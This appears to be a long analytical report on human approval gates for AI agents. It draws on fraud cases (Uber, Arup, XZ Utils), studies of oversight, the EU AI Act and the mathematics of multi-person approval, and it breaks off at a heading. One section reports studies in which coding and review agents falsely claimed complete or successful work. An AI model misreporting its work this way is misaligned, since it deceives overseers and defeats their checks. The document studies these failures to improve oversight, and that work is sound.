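In September 2022 an attacker got into Uber's internal systems after a contractor accepted a single login request. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password and then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which blocked access until the contractor accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts and downloaded internal messages and information from an invoice management tool. Uber had found no sign that the attacker reached the systems that run its apps.

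Uber doesn't give the number of requests, so nobody can compare the case with the formula. Dark Reading reports that the attacker contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as tech support, and told them to accept, which Uber's statement doesn't mention. If that report is right, the attacker combined pressure with a false identity. The repeated requests created a nuisance, and the fake support worker offered a way to end it.

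The contractor had not just tried to log in, which was reason enough to refuse every request, and a call to Uber's real support desk would have exposed the impostor. A second person could also have helped without approving any logins. If the software had alerted the security team after a few refusals, someone under no pressure could have locked the account. Similarly, an approval gate can block an agent from submitting further versions of a request after a set number of refusals.

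### Arup: a fake finance chief

Early in 2024 fraudsters took about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from the engineering firm Arup. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, describes the case without naming the company. An email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain invited an employee to a group video call about confidential transactions. The fraudsters had made the video in advance, using what police believe were public recordings, so nobody on screen was responding to the employee. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message, and the employee authorized transfers to five bank accounts.

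Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quotes a police officer as saying that everyone on the call except the victim was fake, and reports 15 transfers. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but set the doubts aside.

Any unscripted question would have exposed a recording. A phone call to headquarters would also have exposed the fraud, which, according to the Macao government, came to light when staff contacted headquarters. If the transfers were of similar size, a call after the first one would still have saved more than 90% of the money.

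A second approver might not have helped. Kong, in *‘Everyone looked real’*, writes that the fraud fooled "employees" at the Hong Kong branch, although the government's account describes only one. A colleague on the same call would have seen the same convincing faces, but one who saw only the payment order and had to confirm it with London before releasing the money would have had a much better chance of catching the fraud. A second approval adds little unless it is based on evidence that the fraudster doesn't control.

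### XZ Utils: years of help and complaint

Many Linux systems use XZ Utils, a free compression program. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* recounts that Lasse Collin maintained it alone for years in his own time. A maintainer approves changes to a project's code, so Collin was a single approver with a growing queue of changes to review.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public messages. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless, useful changes to XZ. From April 2022 other accounts complained that Collin, the maintainer, was too slow. When one wrote that Collin had lost interest, he replied that he hadn't, but that he had long-term mental health issues and XZ was an unpaid hobby project. The complaints continued ("Right now you choke your repo"), and another account expressed sympathy and suggested that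 he hand part of the project to someone else. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code directly, and in February 2024 they hid a backdoor in a new release. The software developer Andres Freund discovered it a month later, after it had reached test versions of several Linux systems.

Collin saw impatient users and a capable volunteer, Jia Tan. He could have looked for the complainers elsewhere online, where many of their email addresses have never turned up, even in leaked data. But he was a tired volunteer with little reason to investigate people for being rude, and Jia Tan's work was good. Collin gave Jia Tan standing permission, much like clicking "always allow" on an agent's prompt, so the harmful change almost two years after the complaints didn't need his approval.

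The usual remedy for an overworked sole approver is to add another person, which is what the attacker wanted. A new maintainer who can approve changes alone adds capacity but also gives attackers another way in. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, advise projects to have a second developer review changes even when a maintainer wrote them. Under that rule, someone else would have reviewed Jia Tan's changes before the release, but that reviewer might still have missed the attack. The attacker hid the harmful code in test files that few people would read closely, and part of the attack appeared only in the finished download. Collin himself is listed as accepting a later change in which a subtle typo switched off a security feature.

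Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam also describe an attempt on a group, the council of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects. The council received a series of emails urging it to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in one project and to make the sender a maintainer. It gave nobody access. The group may not be the reason the attempt failed, because these senders had done little work on the project, whereas Jia Tan had spent months earning trust.

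Once in control, Jia Tan also gave false explanations for changes. In March 2024 they replaced the files that contained the attack code and said the new versions would be easier to reproduce. Anyone who read only that explanation would have thought the change was routine maintenance.

### When the agent's own account is false

An AI agent can mislead an approver without any outsider being involved, because the agent often writes the explanation that accompanies its request. It is hard to establish whether the agent intends to deceive, but the approver ends up with a false belief either way.

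Suppose the purchasing agent asks to pay $18,400 to a supplier's new account and adds, "New bank details confirmed with supplier." The manager can see the amount and account number, and both match the payment that will run. But the manager can't tell from the payment whether the agent contacted the supplier, so approving it means relying on the agent's claim about its earlier work.

Such claims are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real users and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 contradicted or unsupported claims, which agents had admitted to after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

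These reports usually mixed truth with falsehood. One agent passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. Another reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version. A reviewer who confirmed that the tests had passed, or that the service was healthy, would still have been wrong about the result.

Many false claims don't affect a decision, so the 37% isn't the share of approvals that would go wrong. The users had also chosen to record their sessions on public projects, so they may not be typical.

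A controlled test gave an even worse result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running 12 models. The researchers asked the agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and describe how they had done it. All the files fitted within the models' working memory. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

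| Outcome | Runs | Share of 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Left files out and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Left files out and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% |

When agents skipped files, their reports were misleading 80% of the time. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. An operations manager who approved a software change because "the security review found no problems" would have had no way to tell whether the agent had opened every file.

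Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so agents probably misreport simpler work less often. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Telling agents to delegate work to other agents made them open more files, but some reviews were still incomplete, and 83% to 100% of those were misleading, depending on the model. A manager who gets one summary from a lead agent may be reading claims that the lead agent never checked.

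One possible cause is that training rewards reports that look successful. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They note that OpenAI blamed it for false claims by its earlier model o3 and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Better training may still solve the problem, but a company can't assume it already has.

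When agents' reports are wrong, they tend to overstate what was finished. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that build or improve other agents with records of their work. All nine reports that the records contradicted claimed completion, while none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an approver should spend more time checking claims of completion than admissions of unfinished work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 user reports, 10.3% of its collection, as cases of agents misstating what they had done.

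Approvers often trust these accounts without checking them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This complicates the case for approving plans instead of individual commands. People reject plans more often than commands, which suggests they read plans more critically, but a plan is only the agent's description of what it intends to do. Approving a plan is safe only if the software then blocks actions outside it.

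Giving an approver more detail doesn't always help. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a list of an agent's steps with summaries in between. A new screen showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but barely changed their accuracy. Approvers who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be easier to mislead.

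### Confirming through a separate channel

The best defence against a false identity is to contact the supposed sender using details that didn't come from the request. For the $18,400 payment, the manager would call the supplier on the number in the company's own records, not one in the email about the new account. Hong Kong police recommend a phone call whenever a video or audio message asks for money.

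Police also suggest asking the person on screen to turn their head or answer a question. Either would have exposed the Arup recording, but a live fake could pass. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, describes making a live fake video of himself in about 45 minutes with free software. The video wasn't very convincing, but tests that rely on flaws in the fake will become less reliable as fakes improve.

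The separate channel must also be independent of the agent. Asking the agent whether it confirmed the bank details only produces another statement from the same source, whereas calling the supplier tests the claim. Calling takes time, so it suits rare requests where a mistake would be costly, such as changes of bank details. It also doesn't help when the attacker has invented the person being called, so Collin would have reached the attacker if he had called Jia Tan.

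### Showing the action and the evidence

An approval screen should take the action's details from the call the software will run, not from the agent's description of it. This exposes the simplest false descriptions, such as a payment labelled as a routine update. The software should also require the approver to decide again if the details change after approval.

To check claims about earlier work, the approver needs records that the agent can't write. The best-performing screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that logged the agent's calls and tracked which files came from which data, without reading the agent's account. Participants who used that screen answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57% for those who saw a conventional prompt. The purchasing company could likewise show the log of the agent's contact with the supplier beside the claim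 that it had confirmed the details, and leave that space blank if there was no contact.

In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor missed 13 of 120 violations. If the approver's screen shows a warning only when the monitor detects a violation, the missed ones may look safer than they would with no monitor.

Software can also check the agent's report before the approver reads it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the agent's records. It found 87% of the false claims, and about one in eleven of its alarms was mistaken. The same underlying model found 60% when simply asked to look for false claims. The detector seems useful for showing an approver which claims to check, though its makers tested it only on coding work.

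None of these measures will expose a lie if the records contain the same lie. If a fraudster has already changed the supplier's phone number in the company's database, the manager who calls to check will reach the fraudster.

### Stronger authentication

Authentication proves who is using an account. Stronger methods would probably have stopped the attack on Uber. A physical security key, for example, must be used at the device that is logging in, so the contractor could not have let in a stranger elsewhere by accepting a request on a phone. At an approval gate, stronger authentication protects against someone who steals the operations manager's password to approve payments in the manager's name.

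Authentication gives no protection when the real approver is mistaken. Greig calls the Arup fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and says that the fraudsters compromised none of the company's systems. An employee with real authority approved the payments, and a stronger login would only have confirmed that employee's identity. Authentication also can't reveal a false description of the action, even when there are several approvers, as the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit showed.

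### A protected right to delay

Pressure works by making approvers feel that they are failing if they pause. The complaints to Collin were about slowness. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam list false urgency as a warning sign, especially when it pushes a maintainer to review less thoroughly or skip a check.

A company can reduce this pressure by giving the approver the right to delay any request without giving a reason. The company also needs to protect that right, because an approver whose bonus depends on response times will hesitate to use it. Senior staff should promise in advance that nobody will get into trouble for checking an order that turns out to be real, even one from the chief executive. Somebody else should answer complaints about the delay while the approver checks.

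Delay can also help an attacker, such as one already copying customer records. This is another reason to permit protective actions in advance.

The software also has to allow for the delay. A ten-minute limit leaves little time to reach a supplier by phone, so the approver should be able to extend it. If the software approves requests by default when time runs out, the fraudster only has to keep the manager unsure until then.

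## Accountability: the case for one named approver

After a fraud like the one at Arup, the board, the insurers and the police all want to know who approved the payments. A company with a single approver can tell them immediately. A defender of the design could start from that advantage and argue as follows:

1. When an agent does harm, an identifiable person has to answer for it, because software can't pay damages or lose its job.
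2. People who share a decision put less effort into it and can blame each other afterwards.
3. One person applies the same standard to every request and knows the business behind it.
4. Every extra approver is another person who sees salaries, customer records and unannounced deals.

The defender concludes that every escalation should go to one person, whose approval alone is enough. All four premises are partly true, but even together they don't establish that conclusion.

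### Why a person has to answer

When many people contribute to a computer system, it becomes hard to see who is responsible for what it does. Helen Nissenbaum called this the "problem of many hands", which Elish (2019) discusses in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Several programmers and executives had played a part. Naming an approver identifies one person who could have refused, even though it doesn't reduce the number of people who contribute.

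The law sometimes requires a particular person to make a decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 Australian tax case in which most of the judges held that a computer-generated letter did not record a decision, because a decision required an authorised officer to reach a conclusion in their own mind. Under common law, people who act for someone else also can't pass on their authority without permission, because the person who appointed them chose to rely on their judgment. An operations manager chosen for good judgment therefore shouldn't simply hand the job to a colleague before going on holiday.

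These rules are the best support for having a single approver, but they don't stop others from checking the work. The tax officer can ask a colleague to check the figures, and the company can authorise a deputy in advance. The Australian ruling also raises a problem for an approver who rubber-stamps, because that person arguably hasn't reached a conclusion either.

### Being answerable without being alone

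A person is answerable for a decision if they have to explain it afterwards and bear the consequences. They have sole authority if nobody else can make the decision or has to agree to it. The defender shows that someone must be answerable, but then treats sole authority as part of being answerable.

Suppose the operations manager answers for every payment above $5,000. The company could still require an accounts clerk to confirm the bank details first, let a deputy approve payments when the manager is away, and have an auditor read the log. If $18,400 goes to a fraudster, the company knows that the clerk confirmed the account and the manager released the money.

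Aviation has worked this way for decades. A US regulation quoted by Elish makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" over its operation. But airliners carry a second pilot, who can fly the plane and challenge the captain.

People can also be answerable for actions they never approved individually. Blycha and colleagues give the example of somebody who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. It is fair to hold that person responsible for each trade within those limits, even if they were asleep when it happened.

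A defender of the single approver can reasonably reply that several names on a payment give each person an excuse. The clerk assumed the manager would notice anything odd, and the manager assumed the clerk had phoned the supplier. If a company adds approvers without writing down what each one is responsible for, it may well be worse off than a company with a single approver.

### Effort, consistency and secrecy

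Sharing approval can reduce each person's incentive to check. In the earlier example, a $3 check saved $18.40 on average when one request in 1,000 was bad. If a colleague already catches 90% of the bad requests, the manager's check saves only $1.84, less than its $3 cost. If the colleague reasons the same way, neither checks. Experiments on group effort also find that people often do less when others share the work.

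But being the only approver doesn't guarantee effort. Each tester in Anthropic's trial was the only approver in their session, yet most approved the dangerous command. They had little to lose, so a manager whose job is at stake might do better. A lone approver can also rely too much on software, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done when their AI failed to mark a cancer. Giving two approvers different questions avoids much of the risk that each will leave the work to the other. For example, the clerk could check the account number while the manager checks whether the company needs the steel.

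The argument from consistency is stronger when the alternative is a shared inbox, where the answer depends on who opens the request. An agent that resubmits a refused payment may reach a more lenient colleague. The company can prevent that by sending resubmissions back to whoever refused the original, and written rules help to keep standards similar. But a single approver can also make the same mistake consistently. If the manager doesn't know that a certain command deletes backups, they will approve it every time. The testers weren't consistent either, since they caught less as a session went on. The manager's knowledge of the business is an advantage for purchases, but much less so for databases.

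Limiting who can read requests helps keep them secret. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, five readers bring the risk to nearly 5%. But people who check one part of a request don't need to see the rest. A clerk can compare bank details without opening the contract. Secrecy also protects a dishonest approver, as it did Gerald Cotten at QuadrigaCX. The risk of leaks therefore justifies keeping the list of approvers short, but not hiding the log from everyone else.

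### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators could not measure the water level directly, so they inferred it from a tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error by the operators, who had handled the controls, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with the clogged filter that started the accident.

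The pattern recurred in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misidentified her, and running that software disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charging the safety driver.

The Therac-25 is Elish's counterexample, because the public blamed the manufacturer. Investigators had spent months on the cause before the overdoses became widely known, and the technicians had no way to tell that the machine was malfunctioning. An approver is in a worse position, because the log shows a yes beside the manager's name and the screen showed at least something about the payment. It's easy to say afterwards that the manager should have noticed, even if they had 20 other requests waiting.

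Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea and was writing about public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, so they aren't evidence of how often operators take unfair blame or how courts treat them. Some operators are also partly at fault. The Uber driver, for example, may have been looking at a phone. Elish accepts that people have to be accountable because machines can't be, but objects to holding somebody responsible for more than they could control.

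Green (2021) found a similar problem in government. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee public agencies' algorithms and concluded that people can't do what the policies ask. The policies nevertheless make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, and let vendors and agencies shift responsibility to frontline staff. In 2025, Green pointed out that the people who oversee Google's spam protection have many cases and little time (University of Michigan's Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

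Green would move the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A private company has no equivalent of a public vote, but before its agents go live, it could make its managers show, with seeded tests, that the approver catches bad requests. Testing costs money, and a small firm may not have enough requests to test anyone properly.

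Mitchell and colleagues extend the criticism to AI agents. They argue that developers, the organizations that deploy agents, and users should share oversight, but that almost all of it now falls on users, who lack the means to do it well.

An approver who answers for the agents therefore needs some control over the conditions of the job. At a minimum, the operations manager should be able to demand more information, stop an agent, and cut the number of requests. If only the head of software can do those things, then the head of software should share the blame.

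### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies its oversight rules to systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that buys steel.

The provider, which develops the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

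- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely.

The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must choose the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

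Article 14(5) adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. According to a recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, one of them can be the person operating the system, and the rule is justified by the serious consequences of a wrong match. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. That exception could remove the second check in some of the cases where a wrong match does the most harm.

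None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed their start dates but not the wording of either article. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

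### Could one overloaded approver comply?

One approver can be enough in principle. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, says the deployer must assign oversight to "individual(s)", which allows for one. Another clause, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The two-person rule also suggests that one can be enough, since lawmakers would hardly have needed it if two people were always required. A provider's instructions could still call for more than one approver.

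An overloaded approver is harder to reconcile with the Act's text. Suppose the manager oversees an agent that rejects job applicants and sends 18 rejections an hour for approval. The manager may have the competence, training and authority, but somebody who is 27 minutes behind all day doesn't obviously have the "necessary support". Besanson translates Article 14 into software checks, and such an approver could fail them on speed alone. But the Act sets no maximum workload or minimum catch rate, so a company could argue that its approver was busy but had enough support.

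Commentators differ mainly over what would prove that oversight is effective. Steptoe summarises the duty as choosing suitably qualified people, which a company could document with a job description and a training certificate. Governance specialists in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* put more weight on whether the person can recognise when something is wrong, and caution that human oversight isn't a catch-all. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. An approver with a certificate and a stop button would pass a checklist, but would struggle to pass an experiment if they missed most of the dangers planted to test them, as Anthropic's testers did.

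The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias illustrates the difference. A company could satisfy a checklist with a short course, but the doctors in Pakistan had taken a longer one and still did worse when the advice contained errors. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on both articles, which could settle how much evidence a company needs.

### Recording each approval against a name

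*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes software that would make approvals legally traceable. Under its "Autonomy Under Law" architecture, a registry links each agent to an identified person or company. The responsible person writes or approves rules in advance, and the software checks every action against them before the agent takes it. The software can allow the action, deny it, forward it or escalate it to that person. The agent can't suppress or bypass an escalation, and an approval permits only the exact action the person saw.

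Blycha and colleagues contrast this with approval through a chat service such as Slack, which one current product for supervising agents allows. Coworkers can edit or delete the message, and it may not show whether the approver had the authority to bind the company. Blycha and colleagues' own system records each approval against a named person, so that "reflexive approval is attributable".

The proposal also limits how many escalations one person can receive. If requests exceed a set rate, the software either narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing the agent's powers should shorten the queue, but it also blocks useful work, and an attacker could trigger it deliberately. Requiring a second approver won't shorten the queue if both people must approve, because the first still reviews every request.

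Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture can't control how carefully a person examines a request, and they haven't yet tested it empirically. Without careful examination, a perfect record of who approved what could make the moral crumple zone worse, because it would show that the manager approved the request but not why they missed the problem. The log should therefore also record how many requests were waiting, what the screen showed and how long the manager had to decide. Those details could help show whether the manager was careless or the company had given them an impossible job.

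## Quorum: requiring more than one approval

A quorum is a rule that k of n authorised people must approve an action before it runs. If k equals n, the approvers must be unanimous, so one refusal stops the action. If k is more than half of n but less than n, a majority is enough. With three approvers, a majority rule lets an action run on any two approvals, even if the third person objects.

Suppose the company requires both the operations manager and the finance manager to approve a payment to a new bank account. If the software sends the request to both at once, the review is simultaneous, and the decision comes when the slower one answers. If the finance manager gets the request only after the operations manager has approved it, the review is sequential. This saves the finance manager from reading requests that the operations manager has already refused, but it usually takes longer. The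 company also has to decide whether the finance manager should see the earlier decision. Researchers call the review blinded if the finance manager can't see it.

### Two approvals, or two out of three

If two people must both approve a request and they err independently, a harmful request passes with probability m², where m is each person's miss rate. A 5% miss rate then becomes 0.25%. But the testers in Anthropic's trial had a miss rate of 86.4%, so two people like them would still pass about 75% of harmful requests. Requiring approval from five such people would stop just over half, and bringing the miss rate below 5% would take 21.

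If three people review each request and any two approvals are enough, a harmful request passes with probability

3m²(1 − m) + m³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two people can approve, and the second covers approval by all three. At a miss rate of 86.4%, about 95% of harmful requests pass, more than with one approver.

The table also shows what happens to harmless requests if each person wrongly refuses 3% of them, and how often enough people are available if each is reachable 90% of the time. The decision columns assume that everyone answers.

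| Rule | Harmful requests that pass, 5% miss rate | Harmful requests that pass, 86.4% miss rate | Harmless requests refused | Enough people reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 86.4% | 3% | 90% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 74.6% | 5.9% | 81% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 95.0% | 0.3% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.01% | 64.5% | 8.7% | 72.9% |

The poor result for two out of three is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group decides by majority vote and that each voter independently has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and a large enough group is almost certain to be. Below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best jury is a single person. The testers were right on only 13.6% of harmful requests, so a majority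 vote of five such people would approve 98% of those requests.

A company could easily overlook this, because overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an approver catches harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an approver who refuses 13.6% of the harmful ones and 3% of the rest is right about 97% of the time. A majority vote of three such approvers would be right 99.6% of the time because it would wrongly refuse far fewer harmless requests, but it would also let more of the harmful ones through.

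Two-out-of-three approval can be made stricter without reducing availability. The software asks two of the three people, turns to the third only if one of them doesn't answer, and treats any refusal as final. A harmful request then passes only if both people who answer approve it, which has probability m², and at least two people are still reachable 97.2% of the time. However, one mistaken person can block a useful action. As with a shared inbox, resubmitted requests also have to go back to whoever refused them.

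The availability figures assume that absences are unrelated. If all three managers live in the same city, they are probably all asleep at 2 a.m., so having a third manager doesn't make it more likely that someone can review a request that arrives then.

Requiring two approvals is more clearly useful against theft and dishonesty. Suppose each approver has a 1% chance each year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account. If three people share an inbox and any one of them can approve, the chance that a thief gets the power to approve is about 3%. If two of the three must approve, it is about 0.03%. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading carefully, because the thief can't supply the second approval.

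A quorum also makes repeated fraud attempts much less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, a fraudster had a 64% chance of fooling one approver within 20 attempts. If the fraudster must fool two approvers on the same attempt, and their errors are independent, the chance falls to about 5%.

### Twice the reviewing

When two people must both approve, each reviews every request, whereas two people who share a queue each review about half. If 18 requests arrive an hour and each review takes 3 minutes on average, a single approver takes about 30 minutes to answer, including the wait. With the same assumptions about random arrivals, a decision takes about 42 minutes if two people review at the same time, and about an hour if they review in sequence and the first sends nearly everything on to the second.

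So a quorum doesn't help an approver who is already overloaded. If fatigue comes from the number of requests, the company now has two tired approvers instead of one. A pool of three, with two asked about each request, reduces the load on each person. Each gets 12 requests an hour and answers in about seven and a half minutes on average, though the company pays for three people's time.

### Do people check less when somebody else is checking?

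The calculations so far assume that adding a second approver doesn't change how the first one behaves. Psychologists have long known that people may pull a rope less hard in a group than alone, an effect called social loafing. It tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested whether this happens when people supervise a machine. Thirty-six participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They had two other tasks to do while an automated system reported on a series of reaction chambers, and they could verify each report by opening the underlying readings. Half believed they alone were responsible for these checks. The other half shared the checks with a partner they couldn't see and knew that only the team's result would count.

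People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Between them, partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as often as the solo workers, and independently, they would have covered about 137. Because the system never made a mistake, the experiment measured effort and not how many failures people caught.

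*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) filled that gap with two further experiments. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than individuals. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

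That is encouraging for approval gates, where the software can record each person's decision separately. A record alone may not be enough, though, because approvers seldom learn which harmful requests they missed. Seeded tests could provide this feedback if the company gives each approver their own results. Airport security does something similar by inserting fake threats into X-ray images of luggage.

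Evidence about sequential review is more favorable. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched blurred images for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs, a stand-in for reading mammograms. In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see the first one's findings. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, while pairs found 70.9%. Two people working independently, each as accurate as the solo workers, would have found about 64%, so the pairs showed no sign of loafing. The pairs also raised more false alarms, three per 320 images compared with 1.6.

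Cymek counted a target as found if either person marked it. This is equivalent to requiring both people to approve an action, since either one can stop it.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, although targets remained. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for people who inspected first. Yet they found about as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone, and pairs again did much better than individuals. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in performance.

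An approver with other work to do may behave differently. Cymek describes earlier experiments in which people checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Only those who could see a reliable partner's ratings cut their own checking substantially. Pairs still caught more defects than individuals, whether or not the ratings were visible. The operations manager also has other duties, which is a reason to hide each approver's decision from the other until both have answered. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches likewise requires separate verification.

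People seem to check less carefully the more reliable they think the other check is. Conte and Jacobs started from this idea in *Redundant systems influences on performance*. In a document-checking study that Cymek reviews, the second reader missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader but not after a less reliable one. A quorum that pairs a junior employee with a respected director could therefore gain little from the junior employee's review.

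A trusted machine can reduce a reviewer's effort just as a trusted colleague can. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked people to look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. Gizmodo reports that people found fewer defects when they believed a competent robot had already checked the boards. A company that counts an automated reviewer as one of its two approvals should expect the human reviewer to put in somewhat less effort, particularly if the screen shows that the automated check passed.

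A second person may also fail to correct automation bias. Cymek and colleagues cite two aviation studies, by Skitka and colleagues in 2000 and Mosier and colleagues in 2001, that compared two-person crews with individuals. Neither found that the second person clearly helped, either to notice problems the automation had missed or to reject its wrong directions. The studies didn't measure how hard each person checked, so the crews may have loafed, or the same misleading display may have fooled both people.

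### Sagan's warning

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, gave the best-known argument that extra checkers can make a system less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he examined a proposal to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks and identified three ways it could backfire.

Adding guards or approvers can make a system less safe in three ways. The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats the whole system. An aircraft with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, every extra guard is another person who might be working for terrorists. The second is shirking, where each guard relies on the others. The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer. For example, a company might let its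 agents make much larger payments because it now has two approvers.

The shirking argument depends heavily on how much each person slackens. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, points out that Sagan's example starts with one guard who is 75% effective and takes 15 percentage points off everyone for each guard added. Bunn also considers guards who keep 85% or 95% of their effectiveness each time the force grows by one. Treating the guards as otherwise independent gives these chances that at least one of them succeeds:

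| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second person helps under all three assumptions, which differ mostly on larger groups. Bunn observes that nobody had public data on which curve is right. In the laboratory, pairs who monitored simultaneously without individual feedback did no better than individuals, which is worse than any of the curves predicts, but the results for blinded inspection were better than all three predict.

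Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made the simulated system less secure as guards were added, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire. The simulation has the same limitation as Turan's model of fatigue, because its results follow from relationships the modeller assumed.

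Bunn also notes an advantage of larger groups. With enough guards, a site can require two to be present for critical tasks, so one traitor can't act alone. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version. In an approval system, whether an extra person adds or removes risk depends on k, the number of approvals required. When anyone with access to a shared inbox can approve alone, each added person gives thieves another account that would be enough by itself. When two approvals are required, a thief with one stolen account still needs a second approval.

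NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, notes that more than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft, and suspects that their number was part of the problem. He may be right, but the reviewers may also have depended on the same documents, in which case each could have worked hard and still missed the fault.

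### Double-checking in hospitals

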